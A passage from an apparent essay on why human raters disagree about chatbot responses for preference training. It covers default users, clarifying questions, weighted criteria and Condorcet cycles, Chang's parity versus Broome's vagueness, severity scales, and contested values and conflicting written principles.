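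These rates are far above the 51% to 55% for Gemma and Jamba or GPT-4o and Gemini in the earlier experiment, but GPT-4 Turbo generated the pizza dataset under instructions designed to avoid unclear cases. Pitis and colleagues note that a context as specific as "The preferred response is A" would guarantee agreement but only move the difficulty to choosing the context. Their dataset shows that the right fact can settle a comparison. The results from Malaviya and colleagues are probably a better guide to ordinary requests, where both responses may suit the user and raters must choose by taste.

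### Whether this kind of disagreement persists

Identifying the user can end a disagreement, but only for that request. A guideline has to cover thousands of requests from people its writers will never meet, so they can't know whether the next person to ask about Schrödinger's cat will be a child.

A guideline can tell raters to look for clues about the user, which would help when a user says they "overheard the term". It can also tell raters what kind of user to assume when there are no clues. If the guideline's writers, asked separately, all say they had a curious adult in mind, the raters have found an omission that one more line will fix. If one writer pictures a child and another a student, writing that line means deciding which users the chatbot should prioritize.

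When users rate responses to their own requests, they don't have to guess who is asking. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared responses that used their personal details with responses that didn't. When the model had ordinary instructions to use the details where relevant, people preferred the personalised response 38.7% of the time and the other response 41.9% of the time. When the instructions encouraged as much personal detail as possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

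A user's history doesn't necessarily show what she wants now. A nurse who once asked for explanations suited to her job may want a general overview today. The results varied by model, however, and under ordinary instructions people preferred the personalised responses from two of the three models. The study had no outside raters, so it can't show how much better users judge their own needs than outsiders do. Users' own judgments are also an imperfect standard, since they repeated only 68% of their choices.

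### Default users and invented context

The easiest remedy is to define a default user in the guidelines, with a line such as "Unless the request suggests otherwise, assume a curious adult with no specialist knowledge." Raters would then agree more often, but the physics student would get a response worth 2 to her instead of one worth 5. She could ask again with more detail, but only if she realised that the chatbot had assumed she was a beginner.

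Models already seem to have default users that nobody wrote down. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary responses would suit different people. Gemini rated them better suited to people with a basic understanding than to experts, and better suited to Western, middle-to-high-income, and young or middle-aged users than to others. This evidence is tentative, because Gemini's ratings correlated only partly with human ones (0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income). A written description of the default user could be checked against the people who use the chatbot.

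A developer could instead invent a different user for each request, as in *Contextualized Evaluations*. This covers more kinds of people and tells every rater whom to picture, but it takes longer because each rater has to read several facts and apply them to both responses. The invented users may not resemble the real ones, and about a quarter of the questions did not get approval from a majority of the people who checked them. The developer must also keep the context with the label. Otherwise the reward model's training data will show one rater preferring Response 1 and another preferring Response 2, with no sign that they were judging for different users.

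Models may ignore context even when they have it. Pitis and colleagues told several models to prefer bad responses, but one of the smaller ones, Llama 3 Instruct 8B, still chose the normally better response 86.5% of the time on one dataset. These models are now old, and a model the researchers trained on their own dataset followed the instruction much more often, choosing the normally better response only 29.3% of the time.

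A user's past choices can also provide context. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer a user's profile from earlier preferences. Their reward model's average accuracy was 53% with no profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the true profile. But GPT-4 Turbo had also simulated the five users, and real people are probably less consistent.

### Asking the user

The chatbot can also ask the user a clarifying question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as how much the user's answer is expected to improve the quality of the chatbot's best response.

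If 50% of users are children, 30% are students and 20% are novelists, the chatbot's best choice without asking is Response 2, which averages 3.4. If it asks who the explanation is for, it can give students Response 1 and everyone else Response 2, which raises the average by 0.9 points to 4.3. If the annoyance of answering the question outweighs that gain, the chatbot should give everyone Response 2 without asking.

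Models seem able to learn to ask good questions. Pranav and colleagues trained a model to ask about details missing from image requests, then had 76 people use it and an untrained version to recreate pictures. People answered 2.81 questions on average from the trained model and 4.90 from the untrained one, and the trained model's images moved closer to the target. Rounds with the trained model used more words (267 against 195) but took less time overall. Participants could look at the target throughout, so the study doesn't show how well questions work for people who haven't decided what they want.

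Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models without such training, guided only by a prompt, either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. By contrast, human builders in the task that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined rarely asked about an ambiguous instruction and usually acted on an assumption.

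A chatbot can also state its assumption and continue, which is one of the behaviours that *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) looks for in research agents. It might write, "I'll assume you're new to physics", and give Response 2. The student would still get the wrong explanation first, but she would know which assumption to correct.

Raters may also disagree about clarifying questions, which one rater may see as careful and another as a failure to answer. Zhang and colleagues found that model judges can unfairly penalise responses that ask for clarification. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), simulated users answer the question, and the preference depends on whether the final response fits the meaning they intended, rather than on the question alone. If a direct answer does equally well, it is preferred, so the model doesn't learn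 to ask unnecessary questions.

Asking users about their preferences can also make them review responses less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. The half who first answered two questions about their preferences were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39% for the others.

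In one faulty response, the assistant respected a user's wish to install the lock herself but chose one that would take two weeks to arrive, when she needed it within one week. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty responses when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because the responses they received also matched their preferences better. But a developer who collects a preference label after this kind of exchange will get it from a user who knows what she wanted but may not have checked whether the response meets her needs.

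## Choosing between two responses with different flaws

When two responses have different flaws, raters can disagree about which flaw matters more, even if they know who is asking, share the same tastes and notice every mistake.

### One question and three flawed answers

Suppose a teacher asks for one paragraph to read aloud to her class about when the Eiffel Tower was finished and why it is still standing. Response X gives the correct year, 1889, but never explains why the tower survived. Response Y explains that the city had planned to take the tower down after 20 years and kept it because it was useful for radio, but gives the year as 1899.

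Two raters, Judith and Omar, score responses X and Y from 0 to 3 and agree on every score. X gets 3 for accuracy and 1 for completeness, Y gets 1 for accuracy and 3 for completeness, and both get 3 for format. But Judith weights accuracy at 30%, completeness at 20% and format at 50%, while Omar weights them at 20%, 50% and 30%. Judith chooses X because her weighted totals are 2.6 for X and 2.4 for Y, while Omar chooses Y because his are 2.0 and 2.6.

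The arithmetic is the same as for Ines and Tom's poems, but few people would call a wrong date a matter of taste. Both raters already think Y contains a mistake and X leaves something out, so pointing out the flaws again won't change either choice.

### Majority votes that run in a circle

Response Z is complete and correct, but it is formatted as a table with headings, so the teacher can't read it aloud. It scores 3 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 1 for format. A third rater, Pavel, agrees with all the scores but cares most about accuracy.

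| Rater | Weights (accuracy, completeness, format) | X | Y | Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judith | 30%, 20%, 50% | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | X, Y, Z |
| Omar | 20%, 50%, 30% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | Y, Z, X |
| Pavel | 50%, 30%, 20% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | Z, X, Y |

Judith and Pavel prefer X to Y, Judith and Omar prefer Y to Z, and Omar and Pavel prefer Z to X. Each response therefore beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. This is called the Condorcet paradox, after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

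A reward model gives each response one score, so it must get at least one of these three majorities wrong. To match all three, it would have to score X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, which would make X's score higher than itself.

Turning the scores into probabilities doesn't help, because in the Bradley-Terry model the odds that each response beats the next must multiply to 1 around any cycle. Here the odds are two to one at each of the three steps, so they multiply to 8.

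The raters agree completely about what is wrong with each response, but their preferences also make them look much less reliable than they are. On each pair of responses, only one of the three pairs of raters prefers the same response, so inter-rater agreement is 33%, lower than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

Circles may not be common. If three raters each picked one of the six rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a circle, or about 5.6%. Circles are also easy to miss, because a dataset with one pair of responses per prompt can't contain one. A developer who collected labels only for X against Y and Y against Z would conclude that X is the best of the three, although most of these raters prefer Z to X. Asking for full rankings, as Ouyang and colleagues did, keeps each rater's labels consistent, but the majority's preferences can still form a circle.

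### The small-improvement argument

Judith and Omar each prefer one response. Suppose another rater, Lena, compares X and Y carefully and concludes that neither is better. It would be natural for her to call them equal, but philosophers have an argument that this would often be a mistake:

1. Neither X nor Y is better than the other.
2. X+, a version of X with one clumsy sentence rewritten, is slightly better than X.
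3. X+ is not better than Y.
4. Therefore X and Y were not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other. If two sacks weigh the same, adding a spoonful of grain to one makes it heavier than the other. Rewriting a sentence in X doesn't seem to make it better than Y in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of this argument about preferences to the 1950s. Joseph Raz later applied it to careers. If a career as a lawyer is neither better nor worse than one as a clarinettist, slightly improving the legal career needn't make it better than the musical one.

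The second premise is fairly safe if the improvement is noticeable and has no side effects. The third relies on the intuition that making a sentence smoother doesn't determine whether half an answer is better than a wrong date. Omar's weights are consistent with that intuition, since raising X's total from 2.0 to 2.1 would leave it far below Y's 2.6.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Lena may not know which response is better, and may mistake her uncertainty for a judgement that neither is. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) gives two examples against this explanation. In one, a person tastes coffee and tea and finds that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. If one did taste better to her, she would almost certainly know.

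In the other example, a committee compares the published work of two philosophers. The members read everything, argue about it, consult experts and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang argues that the members have positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who says they are mistaken must explain why people make the same mistake so often. The first example fits a rater who must say which response she prefers, and the second fits one who must say which is better. Chang's reply is weaker for the second example, because a committee can examine all the evidence and still misjudge it.

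Chang also gives a form of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Removing enough detail from X makes it worse than Y, and adding enough makes it better. If adding one small detail can never take a response from worse than Y to better than Y, some version of X in between must be neither worse nor better. That version can't be equal to Y either. If it were, removing half a detail would make it worse than Y and adding half a detail would make it better, so a difference of one detail would take it from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption.

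### Parity or vagueness

Chang's argument suggests that two responses can be compared even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's, then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two can be compared. A small change in one respect shouldn't make comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo.

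The same reasoning applies to the Eiffel Tower responses. A version of Y with an error in every sentence is plainly worse than X. Removing those errors one at a time should never make the two responses impossible to compare. Chang concludes that such pairs have a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par".

Chang's argument applies only when people can trade the criteria against each other. Suppose a guideline instead says to prefer a response only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. X and Y are then incomparable, but a small improvement to one can make it better than the other. In Chang's example, a state that gives two people well-being of 10 and 9 is incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10, but raising the 9 in the second state to 10 makes it better than the first.

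John Broome thinks there is no fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he compares "better" with "redder". Some purplish reds are neither definitely redder than a reddish orange nor definitely not redder, because "redder" is vague. He treats a vague word as a set of precise versions, or "sharpenings". A claim is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening.

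"X is better than Y" is true on Judith's weights and false on Omar's. If each reasonable set of weights counts as a sharpening, the claim is neither definitely true nor definitely false. "X+ is better than X" is true on both sets of weights. Broome can therefore explain why a small improvement to X doesn't make it definitely better than Y, without saying that X and Y are equal or on a par.

Broome used to support his view with a "collapsing principle". It holds that if Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland, then France is definitely better. Luke Elson found a counterexample, in which he wants to holiday in a large country and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better for him, but France isn't definitely better either, because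 it may not count as large. Broome now accepts that the principle isn't always true. Elson, who hadn't set out to defend parity, argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these comparisons without the principle.

Chang's main objection to the vagueness view is that people settle hard comparisons differently from borderline cases. If Jack and Jill have to sort a man with thinning hair into "bald" or "not bald" and choose differently, they don't really disagree, and either could have tossed a coin. But if they disagree about whether Mozart was more creative, each can give reasons, and a coin toss would be out of place. Chang says that whether originality matters more than clarity in philosophy is also a real question, so choosing weights isn't like choosing where baldness begins.

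Chang's description fits the raters quite well. Pavel can argue that children will remember a wrong date, and Omar can answer that they will learn nothing from half an explanation. A defender of vagueness could reply that evaluative words are vague in a way that leaves room for argument. Chang accepts that this is possible, but she says nobody has yet explained that kind of vagueness.

The dispute matters less to a developer who must write a rule. Chang rules out arbitrary choices only where nothing practical depends on the answer, and she allows that someone who must decide instantly may stipulate an answer. A labelling project with a deadline is arguably similar.

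### Forced choices and tie buttons

In a forced choice, Lena must pick X or Y. If the two are on a par, she may be justified in picking either. But if she picks X, her label will look the same as Judith's, even though Judith thinks X is better and Lena doesn't. If "better" is vague, it may also be indeterminate which choice is justified.

The two views differ more clearly over a series of choices. Suppose Lena chooses Y over X+ in the morning and X over Y in the afternoon. She has rejected X+ and ended up with X, which is worse. On Broome's view, one of her choices must have been wrong, though perhaps nobody can say which. On any sharpening, either X+ is better than Y, which makes her morning choice wrong, or Y is at least as good as X+ and so better than X, which makes her afternoon choice wrong. Broome argues that if the responses were on a par, Lena might have done nothing wrong.

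Whichever view is correct, Lena's own choices form a circle, because she chose X over Y and Y over X+, even though X+ is better than X. Chang's remedy for hard choices is to commit to one option, which creates a new reason to stick with it. Lena could make her labels more consistent by deciding to put accuracy first in every comparison, but a colleague could commit just as firmly to completeness.

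A tie button lets Lena avoid choosing, but it usually records that two responses are equal. If she presses it for X against Y and again for X+ against Y, scores that fit both labels must be the same for all three responses, even though X+ is better than X. Theories of choice usually assume that people prefer one option, prefer the other or are indifferent, but Chang argues that there is a fourth attitude. If Chang is right, a tie can express that attitude, though the label records it as indifference.

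A developer can test what a rater means by "tie" with the small-improvement argument. After the rater presses "tie", the developer improves one response slightly and asks again. A rater who thought the responses were equal should now choose the improved one. If she presses "tie" again, she probably didn't mean they were equal, provided she noticed the improvement. It would be simpler to offer two buttons, such as "about equally good" and "different strengths, can't rank". Raters may not use them consistently, but a developer could check that by showing some pairs twice.

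Tie buttons don't help with Judith, Omar and Pavel, who all have definite preferences. The developer has to decide whose weights to use.

### Separate scores and strict priority

One way to make that decision is to ask for a separate score on each criterion and combine the scores later. Judith, Omar and Pavel would then agree perfectly, because they disagree only about the weights. A single overall score, like the one in HelpSteer2, doesn't show whether a 3 means half an answer or a full answer with a mistake. With separate scores, a developer can see which it is, and can change the weights later without paying for new labels.

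But someone still has to choose the weights. Averaging the three raters' weights gives each criterion a weight of one third, and X, Y and Z then each score 2.33. This turns the circle into a three-way tie, although no rater thinks any two responses are equal. Requiring the winner to be at least as good as the others on every criterion doesn't produce a winner either, because each response is the worst on one.

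A weighted sum also assumes that the criteria don't affect one another. Chang points out that values may not combine this way, so losing a little of one good thing can improve the whole. A second explanation would normally make Y more complete, but a false one would make it worse.

A strict priority rule avoids weights by ranking the criteria. If accuracy comes first and completeness second, Y loses to both X and Z, and Z beats X on completeness. Everyone who applies the rule to the same scores gets the same order (Z, X, Y), so the preferences can't be circular.

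However, the order of the criteria can reverse a label. In 2022, InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first when labeling training data and truthfulness first in the final evaluations. A rater using the first order might well choose Y because it answers the teacher's whole question, but she should choose X when using the second.

*Using Model Disagreement to Identify Unstable Regions in MT Evaluation* (Iakivchuk, 2026) examines newer evaluation data with a similar rule. Each translated segment is labeled with the severity of its worst error, so a segment with one major error gets a worse label than a segment with ten minor ones.

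Strict priority gives absurd results if applied literally. It means that any amount of the first value outranks any amount of the second, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls "trumping", after the philosopher James Griffin. Under an accuracy-first rule, a thorough history of the Eiffel Tower with one wrong digit would lose to the correct sentence "It is in Paris." A developer will probably want to limit the rule to serious errors.

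The raters then have to decide whether writing 1899 instead of 1889 is serious. Pavel says it is, because the teacher asked for the year and will repeat the wrong one to her class. Omar says it isn't, because the explanation is right and anyone can look up the date. Their earlier disagreement is now about the word "serious". A completeness rule would have the same problem with X. Raters in the Llama 2 study similarly disagreed about whether some outputs were partial answers or failures.

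The rule can even make small differences matter more. Suppose raters score an error's severity from 0 to 10, and errors scoring 5 or more count as serious. If Pavel scores the wrong date at 5.2 and Omar scores it at 4.8, they must give opposite labels, however good the rest of Y is. With a weighted sum, a gap of 0.4 would rarely change which response wins.

Raters may already come close to putting accuracy first. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's judgements of correctness almost perfectly matched their judgements of overall quality, but they note that raters may perceive an error's impact differently. When moral principles conflict, raters also have to decide which should come first, and they are less likely to agree than they are about accuracy.

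### Severity scales

Defining degrees of seriousness may not settle these disagreements. In the translation data, a minor error typically affects fluency or causes a limited loss of accuracy, while a major one affects the meaning or makes the translation hard to use. If a translator turns 1889 into 1899, the meaning has changed but the text is still usable. Two evaluators could each be consistent for years and still disagree if one treats every wrong number as major and the other only those that mislead readers about the main point.

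Iakivchuk's study, from the 2026 conference of the European Association for Machine Translation, suggests that this happens in practice. The data covered 34,192 machine-translated segments in more than 20 language varieties, and professional evaluators had marked the errors. Iakivchuk reduced the severity levels to three (none, minor and major) and proceeded in four steps:

1. He fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 30% of the segments to predict severity. This was Model A.
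2. He ran Model A on another 55% and divided them into a "stable" group, where it matched the human label, and an "unstable" group, where it didn't.
3. He trained Model B on part of the stable group and Model C on part of the unstable group.
4. He tested both on unused segments from each group and on a separate sample of 5,130.

| Model | Stable group | Unstable group | Separate sample |
|---|---|---|---|
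| A | 100% (by definition) | 0% (by definition) | 61.7% |
| B, trained on the stable group | 91.3% | 20.8% | 62.5% |
| C, trained on the unstable group | 15.2% | 53.4% | 28.3% |

Each model did much better on its own group than on the other. Model B was often confident when it was wrong about unstable segments. Iakivchuk argues that if these segments were simply difficult, the models should have been less certain about them. He concludes that the results are consistent with at least two severity scales in the data, each coherent but incompatible with the other.

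The results don't prove this, because the way he formed the groups would produce much of the same pattern. Model B trained on labels that Model A had predicted correctly, so it would probably repeat A's answers, which are always wrong in the unstable group. Model C trained only on labels that differed from A's answers. A model that only learned to avoid A's answer and guess between the other two labels would be right about half the time on the unstable group and never on the stable one. Model C's scores were not far from that, at 53.4% on the unstable group and 15.2% on the stable one.

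Slips of attention could have the same effect, because if evaluators had mislabelled some easy segments, Model B would confidently give the correct label and still count as wrong. Iakivchuk answers that if the division reflected only Model A's bias, Model C should have done better on the stable group. But Model C had never seen a segment that Model A got right, so its failure on that group is weak evidence of a second human scale. He acknowledges that one model's predictions defined the groups and that the study can't identify where the disagreement comes from.

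It also had no separate labels from individual evaluators, which would provide a more direct test. A developer could give several raters the same 20 responses, each with one wrong number, and repeat the exercise a few weeks later. If Pavel marked nearly all the errors as serious both times and Omar marked only the few that misled readers about the main point, they would be using different standards for "serious". If each changed his mind about many of the errors, a clearer definition might be enough.

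## Contested values and conflicting principles

Raters can also disagree because they hold different moral or political values. When two raters simply like different poems, neither has a reason to mind if the other gets the one they prefer. In a disagreement about values, each side usually thinks the other is wrong, and the response may affect people who took no part in the conversation.

### One request and three verdicts

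Suppose a mother asks a chatbot how to secretly read her 15-year-old daughter's messages. Response A explains how. Response B declines and explains in a paragraph why secret monitoring betrays the daughter's trust. Response C declines in one sentence and offers to help the mother talk to her daughter about staying safe online.

| Rater | Should the chatbot help? | If it declines, should it explain why at length? | Ranking |
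|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Yes | No | A, C, B |
| Dev | No | Yes | B, C, A |
| Hana | No | No | C, B, A |

Response C beats each of the others by two votes to one, although only Hana likes it best. If a developer showed raters only B and C, Marta would choose C because it is the less annoying of two refusals she disagrees with, and Hana would choose it because she thinks it is the right answer. The developer would record a majority for C and miss the disagreement about monitoring. Showing only A and B would hide the disagreement about lecturing.

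Asking the table's two questions separately would reveal both disagreements. The one about lecturing is partly a matter of taste, and a chatbot could largely settle it by explaining itself to people like Dev but not to people like Hana. It can't settle the other one that way, because Dev objects to the chatbot helping Marta or any other parent do something when the daughter bears the consequences and has no say. A developer could therefore ask raters whether they would mind if other users got the response they rejected, since people who differ only in taste usually wouldn't.

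Missing facts may explain some of the disagreement. If the mother had written that an adult stranger was threatening her daughter, Dev might accept monitoring. But if he and Marta still disagree after hearing the same facts, more context won't help them agree.

### Whether "harmful" and "balanced" are essentially contested

One annotator, Dev, calls Response A harmful, and another, Marta, says it isn't. A guideline could define "harmful", but any definition precise enough to settle this case would have to adopt one annotator's view. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called ideas like this essentially contested concepts, and his examples included art, democracy and social justice. He thought people could reasonably argue about them endlessly. He gave seven conditions for a concept to be essentially contested, which can be tested on "harmful" and on "balanced", a word a guideline might use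 for responses about politics.

| Gallie's condition | "Harmful" | "Balanced" |
|---|---|---|
| The word credits something with an achievement | Only in reverse, since it names a failing | Yes |
| It has several parts | Yes, such as severity, likelihood and who is affected | Yes, such as accuracy, range of views and space for each |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes |
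| Its use can change with circumstances | Yes | Yes |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and argues back | In public debate, but raters usually work alone | In public debate, but raters usually work alone |
| All sides look back to a shared original example | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Continued argument can improve how people use it | Possibly | Possibly |

Neither "helpful" nor "harm" fully meets Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. The unmet condition that matters most to a developer is an original example whose authority all sides accept. Gallie used this condition to distinguish a real dispute about one concept from a confusion in which people use the same word for two concepts. If one rater counts only physical injury as harm and another also counts loss of privacy, they may be answering different questions, as may raters who understand "helpful" differently.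 Raters who rank clear cases in the same order probably share enough of the concept to have a real dispute about the rest.

A guideline can still define "harmful" for annotators, for example by saying "For this task, count secret monitoring of a relative as harmful." Marta could apply that rule accurately while thinking it is wrong. Developers have often left the word undefined instead. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cannot or Should Not?* that Anthropic's early constitution, a list of principles for training its models, had an AI model look for "toxic", "dangerous" or "harmful" content and judge for itself what those words covered.

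### Harm ratings across individuals and groups

If values came mainly from group membership, a developer could recruit a balanced panel and compare the groups. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this works by asking 100 Americans to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. Most prompts came from the middle of the range, where the researchers expected people to disagree.

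The researchers also recorded the raters' demographic traits, such as age, education and politics, and measured their values and empathy. Together, these traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27.3%. Raters with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones.

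The 2.3% is low partly because traits can explain only differences between people, and most of the variation was between prompts, which differed widely in severity. A person's past ratings were more informative. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by 25.4 points on average when it had seen the average ratings for 100 other prompts, but by 19.6 points when it had seen one person's ratings for those prompts and was predicting that person's ratings. People therefore seem to differ in lasting ways that their group memberships mostly don't explain.

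Some of that improvement may come from how people use the scale, since a habit of giving high ratings is easy to predict whatever the rater's values are. Ghafouri and colleagues argued from the same data that some raters also contradict themselves.

*DisaBench* (2026) shows that people who rank harms similarly can still give different labels. Four raters judged prompts and responses for harm to disabled people. They ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99), but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. When they labeled each response harmful or safe, average kappa was only 0.31, and they disagreed about 143 of 525 cases. They probably drew the line between harmful and safe in different places, as Pavel and Omar did with "serious" errors.

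Raters also sometimes agreed about a type of harm but disagreed about examples of it. Prompts involving "erasure" received some of the highest harm ratings, yet agreement on whether the responses in that category were harmful was low (kappa = 0.18). A fifth rater settled the 143 disputes by labelling 57 responses harmful and 86 safe, so one person decided more than a quarter of the labels. Each of the four raters gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability, but four people are too few to show how disabled people in general would judge.

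*DICES Dataset* (2023), by Google researchers Aroyo, Taylor and their colleagues, describes chatbot-safety ratings that allow a fuller comparison of groups. The researchers had 123 Americans each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters across 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104.

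The results depend on how agreement within a group is measured. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. One possible reason is the kappa paradox, in which chance-corrected agreement can be low even when a large majority chooses the same answer. Each ethnic group had only 13 to 25 members, so a few unusual raters could also have changed the ranking.

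### Differences within countries

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Most prompts tested one of two differences in values: religion and tradition versus secular reasoning, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. The options were a response for each side, a balanced response, and a model's default. In the paper's illustration, one reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" draws on the user's faith and another gives secular comfort.

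In all five countries, people's scores clustered around "balanced", but many fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Replacing one global guideline with five national ones would therefore still leave plenty of disagreement within each country.

Chance probably accounts for some of this spread. If the prompts divide evenly between the two differences in values, each person saw about seven prompts for each difference. Someone who chose at random among the two sides and the balanced response would be balanced on average but would still have a 25% chance of scoring below 0.35 or above 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

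The researchers also tested 21 language models. Almost all of the models' English responses leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses included a traditional one. A rater who wanted religious comfort would often have had no such response to choose, and the labels could show high agreement because the options left out the disputed value.

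The researchers addressed this by asking one model to write four responses representing diverse values, which raised the figure to 60%. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, with at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. More varied responses will probably also produce more disagreement, even though nobody's values have changed.

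For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. The participants chose their own topics, talked to 21 models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values or controversial subjects, and gave no guideline for what makes a response good.

Before the conversations in PRISM, most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether it matters that a model reflects their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. PRISM is less useful for measuring disagreement about a particular response. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people who gave different scores had usually rated different answers to different questions.

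### When written principles conflict

Developers write principles partly to leave less room for a rater's own values. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the room that remains "discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges. For any two responses, a list of principles produces one of three results:

- consensus, if at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other;
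- conflict, if at least one principle favours each response;
- indifference, if no principle favours either.

In the mother's case, a principle of following the user's instructions favours Response A, but a principle of protecting privacy favours Response B. Neither principle covers lecturing, so neither gives a reason to choose between B and C. A list with only these two principles would leave raters free to follow their own values in both comparisons.

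Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o apply 21 principles to pairs of responses from two public safety datasets, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted on about 15 to 20% of pairs. No principle won every conflict, but human raters in Anthropic's data gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the lowest to helpfulness, obedience and free speech.

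Rewriting the list of principles may only replace one kind of discretion with another. A new principle, "don't lecture users", would favour C over B but might conflict with one about warning people of danger. Narrowing a principle until it no longer conflicts with others leaves more pairs of responses that no principle covers.

Human labels also went against a consensus of principles in 28.9% of the relevant cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) replies that a rater who makes such a choice has more likely misread or ignored the text.

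Neither description is fair to Anthropic's raters, who weren't working from those 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about helpfulness and harmlessness. There can also be a consensus when only one principle favors a response and the other 20 favor neither, so a rater may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list.

The figures also depend on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle. GPT-4o's own preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but GPT-4o had also determined the consensus. People can disagree even about which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to identify the values in social media posts. Raters agreed that one post about invisible disabilities expressed concern for others but not tradition. They disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Across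 all posts, an off-the-shelf GPT model agreed with people less than they agreed with one another. The 28.9% is therefore better evidence of a gap between raters and GPT-4o than of arbitrary choices by the raters.

### How often a specification leaves the answer open

Some developers now write much longer documents, called model specifications, about how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for problems in these documents by generating more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values. One request is for an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve models responded to each request, and another model scored how strongly each response favoured each value. The responses diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

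The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models read the specification and each response, and the researchers flagged a response if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | No OpenAI model flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
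| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When all five models fail, the specification may not allow any acceptable answer. The researchers read some of these cases and found contradictions in the specification. For example, a rule to assume the user's best intentions can favour answering a researcher's question when a safety rule favours refusing it. But all five models can also fail to follow a clear rule, so 5.1% isn't the rate of contradictions. These percentages also don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to make values conflict.

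A specification can also leave open which response is better when every response passes. One user asked how to build tools for self-defence, and all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make firearms from household items. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused. The judges passed every response, so the specification set no standard for a good refusal. It might not help a rater choose between Responses B and C either.

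The judges agreed only moderately about what the specification required, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 over 5,000 responses. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged its omission of well-established science. Adding a sentence to the specification on whether accuracy covers omissions would settle this case, but writing it also means deciding how far a chatbot should go along with a parent's beliefs when a child's education is at stake.

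### Who may decide

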